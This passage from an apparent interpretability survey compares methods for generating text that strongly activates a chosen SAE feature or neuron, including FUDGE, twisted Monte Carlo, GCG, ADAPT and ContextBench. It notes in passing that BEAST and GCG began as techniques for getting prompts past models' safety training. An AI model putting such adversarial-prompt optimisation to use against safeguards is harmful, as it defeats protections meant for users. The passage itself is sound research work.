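Best-of-N doesn't sample from the weighted distribution, although it can come close. With 1,000 draws from the three sentences, it returns the third with probability 0.63 and the second nearly all the rest of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the weighted distribution gives the third about the same probability but gives the first a probability of one fifth.

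A corpus search is a kind of best-of-N. The 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used amount to about 312,000 existing passages of 32 tokens, mostly written by people. Sampling the same number of passages from a prior model that writes ordinary web text is unlikely to do better. Best-of-N makes more sense when a prompt moves the prior model toward text that the corpus lacks, or when steering has already made the feature much more likely to activate.

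### Plug and Play Language Models

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues adapted the image method to text in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). They steered GPT-2 toward a topic or a sentiment with a separate attribute model, either a list of topic words or a small classifier. To steer toward a feature, one can replace the attribute's log probability with the activation $f$. The procedure for each new token would then be as follows.

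1. The prior model reads the text so far. At every layer, it stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, which the attention step uses when the model processes later tokens. Call this whole store $H$.
2. The program runs the model one token ahead and reads the activation. Since it hasn't chosen the next token yet, it feeds in a blend of word vectors, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities.
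3. It calculates how the activation would change with each number in $H$ and adds a small change $\Delta H$ in the direction that raises it:

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} f(H + \Delta H)}{\lVert\nabla_{\Delta H} f(H + \Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

4. It repeats this update 3 to 10 times. Each update also includes a penalty on the KL divergence between the altered and original next-token probabilities.
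5. The model computes new next-token probabilities $\tilde{p}$ from the altered store. The program combines them with the original probabilities $p$, in proportion to $\tilde{p}^{\,g}\,p^{\,1-g}$ with $g$ between 0.8 and 0.95, so a token that was very unlikely to begin with stays at a disadvantage.
6. The program draws a token from the ten most probable, adds it to the text and starts again.
7. After writing several passages, it discards repetitive ones and keeps the one with the highest score.

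In step 3, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the update evens out large and small gradients. The program leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters only the stored record of the text the model has processed. Dathathri and colleagues compare this to a gradual reinterpretation of the past.

When the prior model is also the subject model, the altered store can raise the feature's activation directly, even if the text alone would not. So the researcher has to run the finished passage through the unaltered model and use that activation. The same precaution applies to the related method of adding a feature's direction to the model while it generates text.

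The original experiments compared the effects of steering and best-of-N by switching each on and off. Human judges decided whether the text had the intended topic or sentiment and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Best of several samples | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
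| Steering | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steering, best of several samples | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Picking the best sample helped much more with sentiment than with topic. Dathathri's team think this is because GPT-2 fairly often writes a negative sentence, for example, without steering, but seldom writes about a given topic. Text that activates a rare feature is even less likely to appear by chance, so steering should matter more than selection for producing it.

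The sentiment results also show that automatic measures of fluency can be misleading. Steering alone reduced the human fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79, a large drop on a five-point scale, but perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) barely changed, from 42.1 to 41.8. A researcher who used cross-entropy to check that the text was still natural would have missed the decline.

A topic is an easier target than most features. The score for a list of science words is the total probability that the model gives to those words as the next token. This total is never exactly zero, so a small change to $H$ can always raise it, which isn't true for many features.

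### When unfinished text gives no signal

The feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" has an activation of zero on both "Please don't" and "The bus will", although the first is one word away from a trigger. A program that ranks unfinished text by its current activation therefore scores them equally. Gradients don't necessarily help, because ReLU is flat wherever the feature is off. The program can use the value before ReLU instead, which still varies when the feature is off. But that value measures how close the current token is to activating the feature, and a token that is far from activating it can still lead to one that does.

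With GPT-family subject models, using the maximum activation as the score removes part of the problem. Later tokens don't affect earlier activations in these models, so nothing the program writes next can lower a peak it has already reached. Reaching the trigger is still difficult.

What the program needs is an estimate of future activation. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, give the ideal quantity for any weighted distribution of this kind. For a beginning $x_{1:t}$, it is the average final weight over all the ways in which the prior model might continue:

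$$\psi^*(x_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta f(x)} \mid x_{1:t}\right]$$

Suppose that the prior model goes on to write an activating phrase in 2% of passages that begin "Please don't" and in 0.01% of those that begin "The bus will". Let the activation be 8 when this happens and 0 otherwise. At $\beta = 1$, the values are

$$0.98 + 0.02\,e^8 \approx 60.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9999 + 0.0001\,e^8 \approx 1.3$$

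If the prior model were equally likely to produce both beginnings, the first would be about 47 times as likely under the weighted distribution, even though neither activates the feature yet. With exact values of $\psi^*$, a program could sample from the weighted distribution directly by choosing each token in proportion to its prior probability times the value of $\psi^*$ for the text with that token added. Computing exact values would require averaging over every possible continuation, so practical methods estimate them.

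Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a separate predictor. It reads the beginning of a passage and estimates the probability that the finished passage will have some attribute $a$. At each step, the program multiplies this estimate by the prior model's probability:

$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{1:i})\,P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

For a feature, $a$ could mean that the activation passes a chosen threshold by the end of the passage. The predictor would learn from incomplete text, made by cutting each finished passage off at many points and labeling every piece by whether the full passage passed.

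Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on rhyming couplets. They gave each system the first line of a couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, and it had to write a second line that kept the metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, a fine-tuned GPT-2 21%, and both unmodified GPT-2 and Plug and Play Language Models 0%. In one successful line, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, FUDGE wrote "pretty clear" rather than just "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable.

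Plug and Play steering's score of zero probably overstates how badly it would do on a feature. The method relied on GPT-2's last layer, which Yang and Klein suspect contained little usable information about metre and rhyme. A feature's activation, by contrast, can be read exactly from inside the subject model. Steering would still lack an estimate of the activation that later words will produce.

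FUDGE needs training examples that activate the feature, and these may be scarce. Yang and Klein drew 10 million samples from GPT-2. That many samples would supply about 1,000 positive examples of a feature that activates in one of 10,000 passages, but only about 10 of a feature that activates in one of a million. Their samples contained essentially no correct couplets, but they could train separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, each of which is much more common than all three together. Researchers seldom know how to split an unexplained feature in this way. They could instead train the predictor on corpus passages that activate the feature, but it would then steer generation toward triggers already in the corpus.

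FUDGE also considers only the 200 tokens that the prior model ranks highest at each step. This makes it faster and probably does little harm when generating poetry. But if a feature responds to garbled text or an unusual programming term, the token needed to activate it may never rank in the top 200.

### Keeping a population of unfinished passages

A predictor that is wrong early on can send a passage down a poor path for good. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this risk by developing many passages at once. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, a program keeps $K$ unfinished passages and adds a token to each. It then gives each passage a weight based on how much the new token improved its prospects. If the tokens come straight from the prior model, the weight is

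$$w_t = \frac{\psi_t(x_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(x_{1:t-1})}$$

where $\psi_t$ is a learned estimate of $\psi^*$, called a twist function. The program draws a new set of $K$ passages in proportion to these weights, so promising ones get copied and unpromising ones disappear. The next token is then added to the survivors, and so on to the end. Beam search also keeps several unfinished passages, but it retains the highest-scoring ones instead of drawing them at random.

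At the last token, the program replaces the estimate with the real value $e^{\beta f(x)}$. On average, this corrects for any errors in the twist function, but a poor twist function can still make the results unreliable for any practical $K$. If the twist function gives every beginning the same value, it provides no guidance, and the program only chooses among finished passages by their activation, with about the same limits as best-of-N.

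Zhao's team treat FUDGE as one way to learn a twist function within the same framework. They propose another, which compares beginnings of passages from the weighted distribution with beginnings that the current twist function favours. This creates a circular problem for rare features, because training requires examples of the text that the method is supposed to find. The team address this by using the sampler's own best approximations as examples and improving from there, which can work only if some early samples activate the feature.

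Zhao's team report that the method worked for sampling undesirable outputs from a language model, writing reviews with a chosen sentiment, and filling in missing text. They also provide a way to check a sampler. If it covers the weighted distribution well, its estimate of $Z$ should be close to the true value. In the three-sentence example, $Z$ is 4.61 at $\beta = 1$, but a sampler that never found the third sentence would put it at about 1.63. Someone who saw only that estimate could not tell that anything was missing, so the team also derive an upper limit on $\log Z$. A wide gap between the estimate and this limit shows that the sampler may have missed something. Calculating the limit requires at least one exact sample from the weighted distribution, which is hard to get for a rare feature.

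### Editing complete inputs instead

Wu and Hilton use the same weighted distribution, with $\beta = 1/T$, but one of their methods samples from it by editing complete inputs instead of writing from left to right. Because each input is complete, the method can always compute its actual score. It picks a random position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token there, and accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which makes the sequence of inputs converge to the weighted distribution.

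The goal was to estimate how often a language model makes a rare prediction. The score $f$ is the model's raw score for one particular next token, not the activation of a hidden feature. The prior draws each token independently instead of using a language model, so the inputs in one test are strings of unrelated English words. Generating text for a feature would use the same formula, but the experiments give little evidence about whether that text would be fluent.

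They do show how to turn steered samples into an estimate of frequency. Samples from the weighted distribution $q$ contain the rare event far too often, and multiplying each by $p(x)/q(x)$ corrects for this:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{event}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]\right]$$

In the three-sentence example, the third sentence makes up 0.65 of the samples at $\beta = 1$, and weighting each of those samples by $0.001/0.65$ recovers its original probability of 0.001. The same reweighting could show how often a feature activates in the prior model's ordinary text, and which triggers account for most of those activations. Top examples alone don't provide that information, whether they come from a corpus or an optimiser.

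Wu and Hilton tested predictions with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, on models with one, two or four layers. They let each method run the model about 65,000 times, and measured the true probabilities on about 4.3 billion random inputs. The methods based on weighted sampling generally did better than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, and both did better than random sampling. But if weighted sampling finds no input that triggers the prediction, its estimate is zero.

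Using a language model as the prior would probably make the editing slower. Replacing one word in a fluent sentence often makes the sentence much less probable, so the algorithm would reject many changes and might have to go through several bad intermediate versions to get from one trigger to another. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) works on internal activations instead of text. That may suit estimating probabilities, but it produces no passages for a researcher to read.

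### Few tests on neurons or SAE features

Little published work appears to have used Plug and Play steering, FUDGE or twisted sequential Monte Carlo to activate a neuron or an SAE feature. The results on topics, sentiment and couplets show that these methods can control text, but not how high an activation they would reach or whether the passages would reveal triggers that a corpus search misses. There is more evidence on simpler methods such as beam search, and researchers have also tried guided decoding on brain responses.

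*Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) uses plug-and-play decoding to write counterfactual text for testing models, a task much like writing near misses for a feature. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses sparse features, but to control what a model writes. A researcher testing a feature's label instead needs text that activates that feature in an unaltered model.

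A researcher could also use reinforcement learning to train a generator instead of steering each passage. The reward would be the feature's activation, with a penalty for moving away from the prior model. Zhao et al. show that this training has the same weighted distribution as its target. Training would take a lot of compute for a single feature, but the generator could then write any number of passages with little compute for each.

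Such a generator might cover only some of the triggers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, minimises the KL divergence from the generator to the target, which can stay small even when the generator omits part of the target. Suppose half of the target is food passages and half is sports passages. A generator that matches the food half perfectly but never writes about sports has a divergence of just $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, whereas the divergence from the target to the generator is infinite. A researcher who read only the generator's output could easily conclude that the feature responds only to food.

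## ADAPT and beam search over a model's own next-token predictions

Beam search is a simpler form of guided decoding that needs neither gradients nor a trained predictor. At each step, it keeps the highest-scoring unfinished passages. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) compares beam search on SAE features with a gradient-based search and with a new method, also called ADAPT, that combines the two. The paper also tests whether penalising unnatural text makes the results easier to interpret.

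### Building a prompt from likely tokens

The version of beam search in the comparison is called BEAST, after an earlier method for finding prompts that get past a model's safety training. Each round has four steps.

1. The program takes the 128 prompts it currently holds and looks up the model's next-token probabilities for each.
2. It draws 32 tokens per prompt from among the most probable ones and appends them, which gives 4,096 longer prompts.
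3. It runs the model on all of these and reads the feature's activation at the last token.
4. It keeps the 128 prompts with the highest activations and discards the rest.

After ten rounds, the prompts are ten tokens long and the program has tried about 40,000 candidates. The search is fast because the subject model is also the prior model, so a single run gives both a candidate's activation and the probabilities for extending it.

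The program uses the model's probabilities only to decide which tokens to try, then chooses among the resulting candidates by activation alone. Sampling from a weighted distribution would also favour more probable text. Like FUDGE, though, the program never tries a token that the model ranks too low.

### The trouble with adding tokens only at the end

Cardoso and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a feature that activates only on the token "foo". Once the search finds a prompt that ends in "foo", it has to append another token in the next round, and the score then comes from that new token. Anything except another "foo" scores zero, so the search ends up with "foo foo foo". Different words before the first "foo" might have raised the activation further, but the search can't change them.

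Scoring each prompt by its maximum activation would remove the need to repeat "foo", but the search still could not improve the context before the trigger.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, found similar repetition with a different search method. They searched for prompts that would make a model predict a chosen word, but the results often just repeated that word, so they had to ban it from the prompts.

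ADAPT starts with beam search but also inserts tokens in the middle of a prompt. It picks a position at random and draws a token from the model's predictions for that position. Those predictions depend only on the text before it, so the new token should fit that text but may not fit what comes after.

ADAPT also divides its prompts into three groups, each with its own beam search and starting tokens. Every group has guaranteed places for its best prompts, even if other groups have reached higher activations. The remaining places go to the new prompts that improve most on their own group's previous best. Without rules like these, a search tends to fill up with small variations on a single prompt. The groups give researchers several independent examples to compare, which could help if a feature has more than one trigger.

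The beam searches supply ten starting prompts, and ADAPT then replaces tokens in them over 25 rounds. In about half the rounds, it draws the replacements from the model's own predictions. In the others, it uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which also began as a way to attack safety training. GCG represents each token as a row of zeros with a single one marking its place in the vocabulary. It calculates how the activation would respond to a slight increase in each zero, which gives a rough estimate for every possible replacement at every position. The program draws candidates from the 512 most promising tokens, measures their real activations and keeps the best. The estimates are unreliable because replacing a token is a much larger change than a slight increase. Cardoso and colleagues found that the GCG replacements that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the range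 of estimates, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the tokens with the best estimates.

### Comparing a prompt with the best corpus examples

Activations differ widely in scale between features and tend to be larger in later layers, so Cardoso and colleagues compared each prompt with the same feature's top corpus examples. Their main measure is the activation ratio:

$$\text{activation ratio} = \frac{\text{activation of the optimised prompt}}{\text{activation of the strongest corpus example}}$$

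They also calculated an activation rank, the place the prompt would take among the feature's 15 strongest corpus examples after removing duplicates. A rank of 1 means that the prompt activated the feature more strongly than all of these examples, and 16 means that it activated the feature more strongly than none of them.

Both measures depend on the size of the corpus. The examples came from Neuronpedia, which lists a corpus of 36,864 passages of 128 tokens (about 4.7 million tokens) for a layer 2 feature in the same collection of SAEs. That is less than half of what Paulo and colleagues searched. Searching more text can lower the ratio but never raise it. For example, if a prompt reaches 44 and the best corpus passage reaches 40, the ratio is 1.1, but it would fall to 0.8 if a larger corpus contained a passage that reached 55.

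In a comparison that used much more text, Thompson and colleagues chose random directions in the internal state of the model Pythia-12B and searched for text that matched each direction as closely as possible. With no limit on how unusual the text could be, their search found closer matches than the best passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they limited the search to text about as predictable as ordinary writing, the Pile passages tended to match slightly better. Random directions are not SAE features, but the result suggests that much of optimised text's advantage may come from being unusual.

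### Results on 486 features

Cardoso and colleagues tested the methods on 81 SAE features from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They chose the features to vary in how often they activate, how many different tokens trigger them, and whether activation is concentrated on one token or spread over a passage, so the set is not a random sample.

| Method | Source of new tokens | Prompts kept | Rounds | ADAPT reached a higher activation |
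|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search (BEAST) | Likely next tokens, added at the end | 128 | 10 | On 84.0% of features |
| GCG | Gradient estimates | 6 | 50 | On 70.4% of features |
| ADAPT | Both, with insertions | 10 | 25, after beam search | |

On 78.6% of features, ADAPT also beat an evolutionary search that rewards fluency. GCG beat beam search on 56.4% of features, doing better in the early layers but slightly worse in the last ones. ADAPT matched or beat both in every layer.

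One possible reason is that features in later layers depend on more of the context. In a few prompts that Thompson's team examined, a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B depended on tokens near the end, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones. Changing one token at a time may be enough to find a single trigger word but not to assemble a phrase whose words have to fit together, which beam search does naturally. Cardoso and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

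The percentages compare complete methods, so they don't show how much ADAPT gained from its insertions, its groups or its mixture of replacements. They also don't show how often ADAPT reached a higher activation than the best corpus example, since it could outperform another method while both stayed well below that example.

Each ADAPT search took about 80 seconds on one GPU. Each dictionary tested has about 16,000 features, so running ADAPT on all the features in one dictionary would take about 15 days, while a corpus search covers them all in a single pass. ADAPT makes more sense for a few features of interest, or for a direction that no one has yet searched a corpus for.

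### Starting points and luck

To test how much the starting text matters, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on 50 features from the last three layers tested, with an emphasis on difficult ones. For each feature, they started three searches from a prompt written by a language model and three from random tokens. Starting from the model-written prompt led to higher activations in 62% of configurations.

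This is a fairly small advantage, since 50% would mean no difference, and the comparison probably exaggerates it. The team chose the two starting prompts that had produced the highest and lowest average activation of the six in the main test, so a typical model-written prompt might have a smaller advantage over a typical random one.

Searches from the same prompt also reached different activations, with the best and worst typically differing by about 20% of the highest corpus activation. Thompson and colleagues found far more variation when they ran their own search on one neuron from 60 different random starts, with maximum activations ranging from 2.4 to 10.2. A researcher who ran only one search could easily conclude that the neuron had no strong trigger.

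### Text that activates two features

A search can also aim for combinations that a corpus is unlikely to contain. In a brief experiment, Cardoso's team used ADAPT to look for prompts that activate two features, $i$ and $j$, at once. If the program simply added the two activations, it could raise one and ignore the other, so the team combined them in a way that rewards balance:

$$\left(f_i(x)^{0.1} + f_j(x)^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

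Two features with activations of 10 and 0 get a score of 10, whereas activations of 5 and 5 give 5,120. For one feature that responds to Marvel superhero films and another that responds to magnets, ADAPT produced "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". Tony Stark is a Marvel character, so "Stark magnet" covers both themes. The method didn't work for every pair. For example, two features that need different tokens may be unable to activate strongly at the same position.

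Someone who already knows what the two features respond to can easily understand "stark magnet". The rest of the prompt is close to nonsense, and GCG alone usually produces worse text that mixes word fragments, stray punctuation and several languages.

### Does a fluency penalty help?

Thompson and colleagues used a penalty based on cross-entropy to keep their search from producing gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues later tested whether such a penalty keeps the search from getting stuck at low activations and whether it makes the resulting prompts easier to interpret.

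The first test ran GCG on the 50 mostly difficult features and subtracted $\lambda$ times each prompt's cross-entropy from its activation, with $\lambda$ set to 0.3, 1, 3 or 9. Stronger penalties led to lower activations across the whole set, so the penalty did not help the search escape from poor prompts.

For the second test, three raters, including one of the paper's authors, judged prompts for 60 features, the same 50 plus ten for which a search had beaten the best corpus example. For each feature, the raters saw, in random order, a prompt from plain GCG, one from GCG with a penalty of 1.0 and one from ADAPT. They scored each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples).

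The penalty of 1.0 didn't significantly change the ratings, though it slightly narrowed their spread. For plain GCG, prompts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret (correlation 0.645). Those that activated the feature more than the best corpus example did were overwhelmingly interpretable, even though plain GCG doesn't optimize for fluency. At lower activations the relationship was less clear. ADAPT's prompts were rated significantly higher than those from either version of GCG.

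The correlation may be lower for a typical set of features. The team added ten features with very high activations to a set of mostly difficult ones, and adding extreme cases usually strengthens a correlation.

The raters also disagreed fairly often. Cardoso and colleagues measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.650, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance predicts, so the raters disagreed about 35% as much as they would have by chance. By the usual guidelines, given in *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024), 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions, and anything lower indicates poor agreement. The ratings were consistent enough to show ADAPT's advantage, but may have been too inconsistent to show a small benefit from the penalty.

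A larger problem is that the raters judged prompts made with only one penalty strength, which may have been too weak for many of the features. Suppose a search must choose between a garbled prompt with an activation of 60 and a cross-entropy of 9, and a more natural one with an activation of 57 and a cross-entropy of 5. It will choose the natural prompt if $\lambda$ is above 0.75. If the activations were ten times as large, 600 and 570, $\lambda$ would have to be above 7.5. Most of the features in the rating test came from late layers, where activations tend to be large. Thompson and colleagues had warned that the penalty needs adjusting to the scale of the target and that the best strength varies from feature to feature.

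The results therefore don't support adding a penalty of 1.0 to GCG, but a stronger or better-scaled one might still produce clearer prompts. The results also don't explain ADAPT's higher ratings. ADAPT reached higher activations and started from model-written text, but it also applied its own fluency penalty, which grew to as much as 3.0 during the search.

### Suggesting words instead of penalising them

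A language model's predictions seem more useful for suggesting text than for penalising it. ADAPT's success and the small advantage of model-written starting prompts both suggest this, as do some individual replacements. When Cardoso and colleagues drew replacements from the model's predictions, some of the tokens that raised the activation were ones GCG's gradient had ranked near the bottom. A search guided only by the gradient would probably have missed these tokens, most of which were punctuation and formatting.

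A cross-entropy penalty lowers a prompt's score for every unlikely token, including the trigger itself. If a feature responds to a token with a probability of one in a million, that token alone adds about 1.4 to the cross-entropy of a ten-token prompt. With $\lambda = 3$, this lowers the score by the equivalent of about 4 units of activation. Using the model's predictions to generate candidate tokens instead adds no penalty once a token is in the prompt. However, the rare token might never appear among these candidates, which is a good reason to combine them with candidates from another source, as ADAPT does with gradients.

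Gibberish has disadvantages even when it activates the feature strongly. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) used GCG to find nonsense prompts that make a model continue much as it would after a given natural sentence. A simple classifier could distinguish these prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, using a few of the model's internal values. SAEs learn mostly from ordinary text, so their features may behave differently on prompts that put the model in unusual states.

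Melamed and colleagues also deleted each token in turn to see how much the model's output changed. One token usually mattered far more than the rest, often the final punctuation mark. This was true of natural prompts as well as gibberish ones. A researcher could use the same procedure for features by deleting each token from an optimised prompt, measuring the new activation, and discarding the tokens that make no difference. For example, deleting "aanki" from "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the" would show whether it contributes anything. The procedure takes only one extra run of the model per token and doesn't require the prompt to be fluent.

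### Recognising a pattern and discovering one

The raters in Cardoso's study saw the authors' label for each feature and its top corpus examples, and could look the feature up on Neuronpedia. The study therefore measured whether people could recognise a known pattern in a generated prompt, not whether they could have discovered the pattern from the prompt alone.

The rating scale also favoured prompts that agreed with the corpus. For example, a prompt that clearly contained the pattern but in another language would get a 4 instead of a 5. If a prompt revealed a real trigger that was missing from both the label and the corpus examples, the raters might have seen no pattern in it and given it a 1. It would then have counted as a failure, even though finding such triggers is one of the main reasons to generate text.

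A test without labels would be more informative. Paulo and Belrose (2025) designed one for corpus examples in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* and took it themselves. They read five short passages, four of which activated a feature, and tried to pick the one that didn't. They chose correctly 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the activating passages came from the top of the feature's activation range.

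The same test could use four prompts from independent ADAPT searches. The fifth should come from an ADAPT search for a different feature, because an ordinary English sentence would stand out even to someone who didn't understand what the other four had in common.

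## ContextBench, with a writer model and an infilling model inside the search

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) extends an existing search method in two ways. In one version, a writer model rewrites whole passages, and in the other, an infilling model fills gaps using the words on both sides. These searches nearly always found text that activated a feature more strongly than its top corpus examples. A writer model without the search, given a label and those same examples, seldom did.

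### A varied set of features

ContextBench is a set of tasks for methods that alter a text to produce a particular effect inside a model. Its SAE task has 205 features, 102 from Gemma 2 2B and the rest from Llama 3.1 8B. Graham and colleagues picked them by hand for variety. Some respond to a single punctuation mark, others to emojis, German text or a model's refusals. The team graded each feature as low, medium or high on density, vocabulary diversity and locality, the three properties that Cardoso and colleagues later borrowed. For Gemma, low density means that under 0.1% of tokens activate the feature, and high means over 0.5%.

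Each of the 27 combinations has at least four features. ContextBench excludes features that activate on fewer than 0.001% or more than 2% of tokens. The win rates below are for the 102 Gemma features only.

### Rewriting and refilling during the search

Evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), Thompson and colleagues' search method, is GCG with a group of prompts instead of one. Each place in the group has its own strength $\lambda$ for the cross-entropy penalty and holds the prompt that scores highest under that penalty. The original version has eight places, with $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10. In every round, the program makes 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token, using gradients to narrow the choice of replacements, and refills all eight places from the combined variants. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt to keep the search from getting stuck. The final prompts range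 from fluent to garbled. For one neuron, a fairly fluent prompt produced an activation of 2.59 with a cross-entropy of 4.4, and the most garbled produced 6.71 with a cross-entropy of 12.0.

Single-token replacements work poorly when an important word consists of two tokens, because changing either token alone spoils the word. Thompson and colleagues say this is a common way for EPO to get stuck. Both additions in ContextBench avoid this problem by replacing many tokens at once.

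In the rewriting version, the program pauses every 50 rounds and shows GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation, but not the feature's label or any corpus examples. It asks GPT-4o to write new passages of similar length, including grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts, at least one close imitation of the top prompt, and others that test different ideas about what activates the feature. The program crops or pads these passages to the right length, adds them to the group and resumes the search. If the best prompt were a garbled string containing the name of a river, GPT-4o might write a clean sentence about that river and another about a lake.

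The infilling version uses LLaDA, a language model trained to predict randomly hidden tokens from the text before and after them. Every 15 rounds, the program freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, then freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%. LLaDA replaces the rest, about 20 tokens in each of the 36-token prompts. The likely triggers stay in place while the text around them becomes more natural. The rewrite may lower the activation, since a token's activation also depends on the words before it, and later rounds then have to raise it again.

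Neither addition slows the search much. One round of EPO takes about 1.05 seconds on the team's GPU, so 150 rounds take a little over two and a half minutes. LLaDA adds about five seconds to that, and GPT-4o adds at most 20. With three different starting texts per feature, a full search takes roughly eight minutes.

### Win rates against corpus examples

The comparison uses each method's strongest text among those with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The corpus examples come from Neuronpedia, about ten per feature.

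| Method | Beat corpus examples | Beat GPT-4o alone | Beat plain EPO | Features with text in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO with infilling | 96.9% | 98.6% | 60.0% | 101 |
| Plain EPO | 95.9% | 97.3% | | 101 |
| EPO with rewriting | 94.9% | 98.7% | 57.0% | 101 |
| GCG | 68.8% | 82.1% | 6.3% | 80 |
| GPT-4o alone, with label and corpus examples | 17.3% | | 2.7% | 75 |

Plain EPO already beat the corpus on nearly every feature, so little of that result is due to the two language models. They did help a little with activation. Infilling won 60% of its comparisons with plain EPO and lost 37%, while rewriting won 57% and lost 38%; the rest were ties. Infilling's lead over rewriting, 56% to 42%, is small enough to be due to chance.

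The range of 3 to 9 also makes it hard to see most of any effect the additions have on fluency, because about 90% of plain EPO's prompts fell inside it, compared with 86% for each of the other two versions. Some prompts outside the range may have been too predictable rather than too garbled.

Graham and colleagues also report average activations, scaled so that the strongest corpus example should score 1. Infilling averages 3.79 and GPT-4o alone averages 0.45. However, one corpus example scored 35.38, and some texts scored below zero. For some features, then, the team can't have divided by the activation of the strongest example, measured in the same way, so the averages are only a rough guide. The win rates are more reliable because both texts in a comparison share the same divisor, which cancels out as long as it is positive.

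The advantage of the EPO methods grew with vocabulary diversity, while the corpus examples and GPT-4o's texts stayed at about the same level. This makes sense because an ordinary corpus will contain many uses of a single word, which leaves little to improve for a feature that responds only to that word. When a feature responds to many related concepts, a search can find some that the corpus lacks or pack several into one passage.

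These results depend on scoring a passage by its strongest token. When the team instead used mean activation over the passage as both the search target and the score, infilling only tied with corpus examples (50.0%). Plain EPO beat the corpus examples on 67.3% of features, and GCG beat them on 75.2%. Infilling may do worse on the mean because the natural words that LLaDA adds around a trigger mostly don't activate the feature, which lowers the mean but not the maximum. GCG also produced a cluster of prompts with high means and fairly low cross-entropy, as one would expect from prompts that repeat their trigger.

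### What the cross-entropy range lets through

The upper limit of 9 is meant to keep out gibberish, and the lower limit of 3 to keep out repetitive text, which is very predictable. Graham and colleagues say the range roughly matches text written by people.

ContextBench's cross-entropy range of 3 to 9 allows very unlikely text but excludes some ordinary text. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token passages from the Pile and found an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, which puts 9 almost five standard deviations above the average. One of their own optimised prompts, "canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The", has a cross-entropy of 8.8 and would fall within the range. About a quarter of ordinary passages would fall below 3 if the values follow a bell curve. Thompson's team used a different model and shorter passages, so the figures don't transfer exactly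 to ContextBench. But the range excluded 208 of ContextBench's 1,011 corpus examples, all of them real text.

To check whether cross-entropy measures fluency, Graham's team asked five people to rate 80 generated texts from 0 (incoherent) to 5 (perfectly natural). The average ratings followed cross-entropy closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between fluency and predictability. The texts came from a separate task, in which each method rewrites one sentence of a short story to change the word that a model predicts next. They ranged from GPT-4o's polished sentences to EPO's garbled ones, and almost any sensible measure would rank those correctly. The result supports using cross-entropy to tell clean text from gibberish, but it doesn't show that 9 is the right limit, or that the same limit should apply to a story sentence and a passage aimed at a feature for program code.

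### Why GPT-4o seldom beat the corpus on its own

GPT-4o's 17.3% is 13 of 75 features. It had six attempts per feature, with no feedback on how strongly each one activated the feature. The corpus examples it had to beat were the strongest in a collection of several million tokens. It was told to reuse the key concepts in those examples and match their tone, which is not an obvious way to surpass them.

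The range of 3 to 9 also worked against GPT-4o. Only 261 of its 612 texts fell inside the range. Those averaged 0.45 on the team's scale, but all 612 averaged 0.68, so the excluded texts averaged about 0.85, roughly the same as the corpus examples. Most of the excluded texts were probably too predictable, since GPT-4o writes smoothly. The limit was meant to remove repetition, but it seems to have removed many of GPT-4o's better attempts. The doubts about the scale apply here too, and a few extreme values could shift these averages, but the win rate of 17.3% probably understates what GPT-4o could do.

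Even so, the gap between 17% and 97% is far too wide for the range to explain all of it. GPT-4o's results in the story task suggest that the lack of a clearly stated goal also contributed. In that task, the researchers told it which word the subject model should predict, and it beat plain EPO on 87.5% of stories and EPO with rewriting on 83.3%. For an SAE feature, a writer model has only a label, which may be wrong, and a handful of examples.

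The win rate is also a poor measure of how well a writer model can test a label. Such a test needs passages that activate the feature if the label is right, but they don't have to beat the strongest corpus example. If that example reaches an activation of 40 and a written passage reaches 25, the passage loses the comparison but is still good evidence that the label describes something the feature responds to.

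### Recent celebrities and the number 1

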